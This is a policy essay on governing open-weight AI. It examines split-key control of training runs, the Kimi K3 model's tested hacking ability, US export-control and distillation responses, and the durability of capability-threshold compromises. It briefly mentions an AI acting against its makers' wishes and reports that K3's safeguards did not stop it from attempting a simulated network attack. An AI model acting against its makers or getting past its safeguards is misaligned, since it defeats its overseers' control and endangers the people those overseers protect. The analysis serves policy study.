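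Split keys could reduce that danger if changing the rules took more approvals than enforcing them. For example, three of five keyholders might be able to pause a training run, while an update would need all five and a month's public notice. The chips' owners would choose one of the five, who could then block a bad update but not a pause that three others supported. This protection would fail if one government could arrest all the keyholders or order the manufacturer to ignore them, so the keyholders and manufacturers would have to be in several countries.

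The monitoring equipment that Cankaya proposes is easier for the decentralizing camp to accept because it cannot shut down the computers it monitors. If an operator disconnects it, the hashes stop arriving and the other side knows, but the computers keep running. Governments then have to decide how to respond. The centralizing camp would lose the ability to stop a dangerous system instantly, an ability it wants most when an AI is already acting against its makers' wishes.

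## Can a compromise survive open models released abroad?

An inspector can enter a foreign data centre only with the host country's consent, and a national law cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model. Suppose American developers promise not to publish any model above a certain level of hacking skill until defenders have had 24 months to prepare. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after six months, defenders get only six months, even if every American company keeps its promise.

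Once a strong open model is released abroad, the bargain fails both camps. The centralizing camp accepted the free release of weak models in return for keeping strong ones away from attackers, who now have one anyway. The decentralizing camp gave up strong American open models, so its members must choose between a closed American model and an open foreign one.

### How dangerous was Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. According to AKE Group's *China* (2026), independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several combined tests of ability, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

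K3 was much further behind at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

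The testers also had the models attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. K3 would have exceeded a legal threshold based on that ability, but not one based on taking full control of a computer through a browser flaw.

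### What K3's licence gives Washington

People can download K3 and use it inside their own organisations for free. But according to a clause quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Seven providers were already offering K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights.

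Interconnected, a technology newsletter, points out that this clause makes K3 easier to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit a plain download, because they could treat it as an exempt transfer of information. But a contract with Moonshot is clearly a business transaction. The Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and sanctions would forbid the contract outright. Moonshot could avoid this by dropping the clause from its next licence, though it would lose the revenue.

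### What could each response stop?

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Three days later, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By mid-October the administration had not listed any for distillation.

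| Response | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | American companies building products on the model | Criminals, and everyone abroad |
| Limits on hosting | Cheap access through American cloud companies | People who run their own copy or use a foreign host |
| Chip export controls | Some training of later models | Copies people already have |
| Action against distillation | Some copying of American models' skills | Skills the developer produced itself |
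| Agreement with China on testing | Publication of Chinese models that fail | Secret models, and developers in other countries |

A ban on business use would do the least for safety because, as Amodei said in July, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It could also be expensive. The head of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, called a ban on open models an existential threat to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

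Limits on hosting would do more, because K3 is too large for most people to run. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or 1,560 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes 20 of them:

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5

A casual criminal who needs a cheap account might give up. But if each chip rents for $3 an hour, a gang could run its own copy for $60 an hour. The limits would also affect large American companies, since Nvidia was offering the model by August (NVIDIA, *Kimi-K3*, 2026).

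### Chips and copied answers

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at chokepoints, where a few suppliers control something many people need. The weights are no longer a chokepoint because anyone can copy them, but advanced chips are, since a developer needs thousands of them to train the next model and a hosting company needs many to serve the current one.

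According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused Moonshot of getting around the existing chip controls. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

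In November 2026 the US adopted a rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Controls on shipments alone don't stop a company from using chips in another country's data centre.

The rule doesn't need China's consent, and if it slows Moonshot's training, it could give defenders more time before each new model. But slower training would also delay Moonshot's harmless models and lengthen the lead of the closed American developers that the decentralizing camp distrusts. The rule would become less effective as Chinese companies made better chips. Semafor judged that export controls had kept China from developing full frontier models but had not prevented efficient distilled ones. Nvidia wants looser controls, arguing that chip sales keep China dependent on American infrastructure.

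Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale while switching between methods of access to avoid detection. The Chinese government denies that the country's developers have used distillation unfairly. Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days when K3 launched, so its answers could have shaped the last stage of K3's training but hardly the whole model.

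The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this kind of copying "adversarial distillation". Its definition covers large-scale extraction of a model's abilities for a foreign adversary through unauthorised access, such as using false credentials or evading location restrictions (CNAS 2026). American developers can close the accounts involved and warn one another. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that large-scale distillation takes a lot of computing power, so chip controls also limit it.

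Mike Masnick argued against a crackdown on distillation on the grounds that safety tests would catch a dangerous ability however a model acquired it. That argument is weaker for foreign models, which may never be tested. According to Just Security, research also suggests that a distilled model can keep strong abilities while losing some of the restraints on their use. A crackdown could therefore reduce the danger from foreign open models, but only to the extent that their developers depend on distillation.

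### Opposite conclusions from the same model

Supporters of centralized control conclude from K3 that limits must become international. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board".

The decentralizing camp concludes that domestic limits mostly hurt the people who obey them. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from China, which Just Security notes the company ran on its own infrastructure. If the US had banned Chinese models and American companies had released no open model as good, Hugging Face would have faced the attack with weaker tools. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and that they abandon export controls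 that fail to achieve their aims.

This camp also fears losing the foreign market to Chinese developers. Hedlin argues that closed American models cannot displace Chinese open ones abroad, because open models are often cheaper and let businesses keep their data on their own systems. If the US stopped releasing open models, other countries would rely on whatever safeguards Chinese developers chose to include.

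K3 supports the decentralizing camp's case only for models no more capable than K3. If an American company had published a model with K3's hacking skills in July, it would have given attackers little they couldn't soon download anyway. Publishing one of the models that took full control in about half of the browser tests would have given them new capabilities. The argument that "the Chinese will publish it anyway" is weak while the American model is well ahead, and becomes a good one once they have published an equivalent.

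International limits may be unachievable even if the centralizing camp is right that they are needed. If American developers accept strict rules while diplomats negotiate, and the talks fail, the decentralizing camp will have made concessions without getting the protection they were meant to secure.

### Countries that want to depend on neither power

Other governments have their own reason to want open models. After the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they knew that Washington could cut off a closed American model overnight. According to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen within two days of the order. Another Lawfare article reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open models as "something you can control".

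That control is incomplete. China cannot take back weights that Malaysia has already downloaded, but it could stop the next model from leaving the country. In July, Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. Malaysia also still needs chips and data centres. Lawfare compares free weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese telecom companies used to enter poorer countries, where the other parts of the system were more expensive.

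CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, links the future of open models to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without needing another country's permission. A government that values this could see an agreement between the US and China to restrict open models as two suppliers dividing the market. It might accept the restrictions more readily if it had a say in the tests and a guarantee that neither country could cut off the models it was allowed to use.

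### Would China test for biological weapons?

Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because it is in China's interest too. His argument is good, since a terrorist who used a Chinese model to make a contagious virus could kill people in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago. Hedlin cites the US sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, as a precedent for cooperation between rivals.

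But China would have to accept tests promoted by people who also want to keep it behind. In his July statement, Amodei suggested cooperation but also asked the US to deny China powerful chips. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* that Chinese officials and state-backed media already saw the accusations against Moonshot as part of an American effort to contain China's rise in open models. Hedlin warns that an American proposal for joint rules on open models would look like a pretext if the US had no open model strong enough for the rules to affect. He therefore wants the US to build such models, so that both governments would give up something comparable.

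The talks in autumn 2026 produced only agreements to communicate. When Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

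Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. That month, the US adopted its rule on remote access to chips.

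This record shows that the two governments will discuss accidents, which somewhat supports Amodei's position. It contains no evidence that China would hold back a model because of a test result.

A narrow agreement on biology would be easier to check than most arms control agreements. Each government could test its country's models with its own secret questions and promise to prevent the publication of any that failed. Neither would need inspectors in the other's data centres, because each could download and test the models the other side published. The check would come too late to recall a dangerous model, and it would not reveal a secret military one. But a government that broke the promise would be caught in public and would have put its own population at risk.

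### What keeps its value without China

Public funding of defence loses the least value when open models are released abroad, because it helps no matter who made the attacker's model. Clauses that end emergency powers also keep their value, because they protect Americans from their own government.

Even if Chinese developers release open models, embedded evaluators and safety duties would still help keep American companies' own models under control and their internal use visible. However, competition from abroad would make companies and politicians less willing to accept rules that slow development.

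Testing is still partly useful for models that no American law covers. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. That left defenders very little time to prepare, but they at least learned what kind of attack to expect. A standing team that tested every strong foreign model as soon as it appeared could provide such warnings without an agreement with China.

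Foreign open models do the most to weaken delays and thresholds for open release, which are useful only while American models are ahead. In hacking, that lead is several months. Congress could account for this in the law by ending a restriction on an American model once someone abroad had published an equally dangerous one. The comparison would have to cover the specific danger rather than general ability. In July, K3 ranked third overall but could not take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws, so a comparison of general ability would have ended a restriction on hacking too early.

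## Do threshold compromises settle the conflict or postpone it?

Even if every developer in the world obeyed the same capability threshold, the two camps would still disagree about who should control a dangerous model. They would have agreed only that a later test would determine whose policy applies. Such a deal postpones the conflict unless the losing side has a good reason to accept the result.

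### Agreement without shared reasons

As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two legislators might vote for the same ban on leaded petrol, one to protect children and the other to help an unleaded refinery in her district. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability.

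*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) separates agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. "Nobody may publish a dangerous model" is an abstract formula, and it becomes a practice only when somebody specifies the test, the failing score and the penalty.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about much more capable future systems. They recommended this kind of agreement when people cannot resolve the underlying dispute soon and a practical problem is urgent. Many in the decentralizing camp would deny the urgency.

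Stix and Maas also warn that people who skip the underlying argument may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly over a new question. Such an agreement may also stop a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result, in their view, is agreement on a principle so vague that nobody has to do anything, because it hides the dispute without producing a policy.

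Constitution drafters often postpone questions deliberately. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) checked 981 national constitutions for 120 issues and found that 59 percent explicitly left at least one of those issues to later legislators. The paper explains this by decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and error costs, which are the harm done when a rule turns out differently from what its drafters expected. Postponement can reduce both. It also makes losing less serious, because the losing side can try again with an ordinary majority. Constitutions with more of these clauses tended to last longer, although the clauses may not be the reason.

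### Why both camps can expect to win

A simple example shows why a threshold appeals to both camps. Suppose each camp values winning at 1 and losing at 0. If they fought now in Congress and the courts, each would expect 0.5. Instead, they agree that strict controls will begin if any model crosses a certain threshold within five years, and that developers may publish freely if none does.

The centralizing camp thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model will cross the threshold. The decentralizing camp puts the chance at 20 percent, so it too expects to win with a probability of 80 percent. Each camp values the deal at

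0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Together they value it at 1.6, but only 1 is available. The other 0.6 comes from their conflicting forecasts. Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments also relies on the parties having different forecasts.

The deal therefore depends on continued disagreement, and new evidence can break it before any model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that after two years of tests, both camps put the chance that a model will cross it at 60 percent. The decentralizing camp then values the deal at 0.4 and would do better to fight at once, if it can leave the deal without a large penalty.

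Once the result is known, the loser has 0. Reopening the fight would give it 0.5 minus whatever it loses in the process, so it will accept the result only if those losses are more than 0.5.

If the cost is lower, the deal was never worth 0.8 to anyone who thought ahead. Say reopening costs the loser 0.1 and the winner nothing. Each camp should then expect

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48

That is slightly worse than fighting immediately. Real outcomes are rarely all or nothing, and delay has benefits that these figures leave out. But the example shows why it matters so much how hard a compromise is to reopen, and most AI rules have been easy to reopen. Companies have rewritten their own frameworks, and officials put an exemption for open models into the August 2026 framework and were reconsidering it within days.

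### Four ways the dispute returns

The losing camp can dispute the measurement, the level of the threshold, the response or the authority to enforce it.

A dispute over *measurement*, about whether a model has crossed the threshold, can arise even when the threshold is a number of computing operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging an existing model, or spending more computation when running the model. The last method, called inference scaling, includes letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. It could allow a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to match one trained with 10²⁶. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the former American one and the emerging British rules all leave out computation spent after training.

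The level of a threshold is hard to settle because lawmakers choose it partly for convenience. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. The EU chose 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. None of these figures measures danger directly, so a camp that dislikes the result can always argue for a different figure.

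People who agree that a model has crossed the threshold may still disagree about how to respond. One side may want the developer to stop training, while the other thinks better filters are enough. Anthropic's 2026 revision mostly changed what the company promised to do about dangerous abilities, so a clear threshold would not have prevented the change.

The dispute over *authority* is about who may enforce the rule. Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. He had the power to end the rule without showing that the threshold was wrong.

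A more exact threshold helps with only some of these disputes. A side that loses the argument over the test can still ask for a weaker response or help elect a president who will cancel the rule.

### How a compute threshold erodes

The meaning of a compute threshold changes as developers find better training methods and data, even if nobody challenges the threshold itself. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about tenfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure above that range, based on the models that used the least computation to reach each level of capability.

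Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the legal threshold is 10²⁵. If the computation required falls by a factor of r each year, developers can train the same ability below the threshold after

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r years

| Yearly fall in the computation required | Time until developers can stay below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
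| 50-fold | 7 months |

Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep up. At Epoch AI's central estimate, they would have to cut it to 10²⁴ operations after one year and 10²³ after two. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. If a rented chip costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²³ operations costs about $200,000. A law meant for a few giant companies would then apply to universities and small startups.

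A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If only the leading developer reaches the threshold today, a developer that uses a twentieth as much computation, and increases it at that rate, will cross the threshold in less than two years.

The centralizing camp will want to lower the threshold because models that are cheap to train have become dangerous, while the decentralizing camp will want to raise it because ordinary developers now have to comply, and both complaints can be correct at the same time.

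The cost of running models is falling as well. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 million of model use today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the cost of planning an attack may fall at a different rate. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Still, a threshold based on spending after training would also go out of date.

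For these reasons, Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen and add other controls on how people run models. This is sensible because a first screen can misclassify some models without settling the whole dispute.

### What the camps can gain by waiting

Early rules may be badly wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It published the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If Congress had made GPT-2's abilities the permanent limit for open models, the law would have banned nearly every useful open model since.

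People can also misjudge which side a rule will help. In the 1990s, Taiwan's opposition party pushed for limits on the president's power because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. Ginsburg and Dixon recount that the party then won the presidency in 2000 and was hampered by the controls it had demanded. AI's two camps could make the same mistake. Supporters of a strong regulator may see their opponents appoint its director, and supporters of weak rules may see a company they distrust benefit most.

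Waiting gives testers time to narrow the factual dispute. After several open models with strong hacking skills have circulated for two years, the centralizing camp should lower its estimate of the danger if attacks haven't increased, and the decentralizing camp should raise its estimate if they have risen sharply. The evidence will be weaker for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and a few years without an attack would show little.

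Trust can also grow if each side makes small promises that the other can check. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. AI developers could start with something less demanding, such as reporting incidents on time. A company that did this for three years would have a record that its critics could examine.

### What either camp can lose by waiting

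These benefits matter little if one side suffers a permanent loss in the meantime. *Living to Fight Another Day* (Dixon and Issacharoff, 2016), a study of courts that put off difficult decisions, warns that delay sometimes "simply postpones an inevitable conflict".

The political scientist James Fearon explored a related problem in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so rational governments should prefer a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises his two main reasons they may fail to reach one. Governments have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. A country that expects to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise and may prefer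 to fight while it still can.

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power cause several versions of the commitment problem. In one version, two sides bargain over something that will change their future bargaining power. Powell's example is the bargaining over Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Advanced AI may be another case, because whoever controls the best models may gain the money, weapons or influence to win the next dispute. The camps would mostly fight through elections, lawsuits and lobbying rather than war, but a company or government that gained enough power while everyone waited for a test could ignore the result.

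In the earlier example, each camp valued the deal at 0.8. Now add a 10 percent chance each year that it suffers an irreversible loss, which leaves it with 0. After n years, the deal is worth

0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

This is 0.52 after four years and 0.47 after five, so the camp should accept a wait of four years but not five. If the risk is 20 percent a year, the camp should wait no more than two years. The camps may need different limits because they fear different losses.

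A shift in power can also make a bad deal look stable. If the losing side's chance of winning a new fight drops from 0.5 to 0.1, it will give up whenever reopening the deal costs more than 0.1. It would then accept the deal only because it had become too weak to challenge it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists developments that could stop governments from restraining AI later. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, or the discovery of more efficient training methods. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett also warns that there may be no visible point of no return, so governments should act before they have clear evidence of danger.

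Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his list reflects the centralizing camp's fears. He counts the growing influence of AI companies as reversible, but the decentralizing camp would disagree if one company had AI far ahead of everyone else's.

Barnett proposes keeping the option of restraint open by tracking AI chips, limiting small buyers' direct purchases, keeping chip production concentrated among a few producers, and requiring developers to report their models' capabilities. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, but some would put more of the world's computing power under the control of large cloud companies. Measures that preserve one camp's options can therefore remove the other's. A fair waiting period would have to limit what the holders of closed models can do as well as who can buy chips.

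Openness about new sources of power would help. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who found that fully visible military investments don't cause preventive wars when the investments take time to pay off. The other side can see the shift coming and deter it. A giant data centre fits this fairly well, since it takes about two years to build. But a company can discover a better training method in secret and use it immediately.

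### Making postponement productive

A good threshold agreement makes the result harder to dispute and easier for the loser to accept. It needs five features.

The camps should agree on the tests before they know which side will benefit, because once a model has failed, everyone can see which side a change to the method would help. They need to specify which version of the model to test, which tools it may use, how much computation it may use on each task, and what result counts as crossing the threshold.

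The agreement should name who makes the final decision. If Congress names two agencies without ranking them, the losing side can take its case to whichever agency is more sympathetic.

Iraq's 2005 constitution shows what can happen when a compromise has no default in case the judges disagree. It called for a committee to form immediately and propose amendments within four months. According to Ginsburg and Dixon, the committee took nearly a year to form, and its proposals then stalled in parliament. The constitution had postponed the dispute by a few months, too short a time for the political divisions to heal.

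The default outcome when a panel deadlocks over an AI model should not reward the side that caused the deadlock. If the developer could then publish the model, panel members who favor openness would only need to stall, and if the model stayed secret indefinitely, their opponents would have the same incentive. Congress could instead freeze the model for 90 days, during which the developer could test it but not publish it or use it for anything else. A court would then have to decide. The freeze would hurt the developer even if the model was harmless, so the deadline would have to be firm.

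**Compensation for the loser.** Suppose the loser receives a share, k, and the winner gets 1 − k. The loser will now accept the result if reopening the fight costs more than 0.5 − k. When they sign, each camp still expects

0.8 × (1 − k) + 0.2 × k = 0.8 − 0.6k

| Loser's share | Reopening must cost more than | Value to each camp at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
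| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

Both camps still prefer the deal to an immediate fight with any share below 0.5. If a model crossed the threshold, compensation for the decentralizing camp might include outside inspection of how the developer uses the model. If no model crossed it, the centralizing camp might get money for defence and early warning of each release.

The winner must not be able to cancel the compensation later. A promise to fund defences after the test has the same weakness as a rising country's promise to remain peaceful. Congress could put the money in an independent fund when it passes the law, and inspectors could start work before anyone knows the result. But no payment would make up for a pandemic or a permanent dictatorship, so the agreement also has to reduce those risks during the wait.

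**Scheduled revision.** A scheduled revision keeps the rule and updates it, unlike a sunset clause. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold that officials update annually can be too high by a factor of 10 just before each update. Updating it every six months would reduce the error to a factor of about 3.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's computation threshold through a delegated act, without passing a new law. This is fast, but it gives officials considerable power. A legislature could let them change only the level of the threshold, limit the size of each change, and require them to publish the calculation. Without these limits, every revision could restart the whole dispute.

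Revisions can also come too late. Canada's 1982 constitutional charter included an extremely controversial clause that let legislatures override certain rights. By 2006 people had come to see the clause as part of the system, and a proposal to prevent its use attracted little support. An AI company's privileges could become just as hard to remove if the first review came after ten years.

### A bargain that held and one that broke

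South Africa's compromise on land lasted, at least in the sense that the dispute stayed within parliament and the courts. During the transition from apartheid, the National Party wanted to protect existing property, while an important faction of the African National Congress considered redistribution essential to democracy. The 1996 constitution required the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures" to widen access to land, and left most of the details to later laws.

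Ginsburg and Dixon report that this allowed the government to change its grants as it learned which kinds of farming worked. Landowners kept a right to compensation, and parliament, ministers and judges each had a recognised role. In 2021 an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation fell short of the required two thirds in parliament. The postponement harmed people without land. According to a government audit published in 2017, white owners still held 72 percent of individually owned farmland.

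The American bargain over slavery broke down. At the constitutional convention of 1787, southern delegates agreed that Congress could regulate trade by a simple majority. In return, Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people for 20 years. Some historians think the southerners expected to control Congress by the time the limit expired because the population would grow fastest in the southwest, but it grew fastest in the northwest.

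Congress kept to the date and banned the imports from 1 January 1808, but slavery itself continued. In 1820 Congress prohibited slavery north of a line across much of the western territory, except in Missouri, but it repealed that restriction in 1854. Each new state brought two senators, so a decision about slavery in one territory also affected later votes in the Senate. Eleven southern states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Enslaved people had no say in any of these bargains and suffered most from the delay.

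South Africa's parliament could revise its land policy many times without permanently changing which side held power. In the United States, the side that won the disputed territory also gained votes in later disputes. An AI threshold is closer to the American case if the developer or government that keeps a restricted model can use it to gain power over whoever sets the next threshold.
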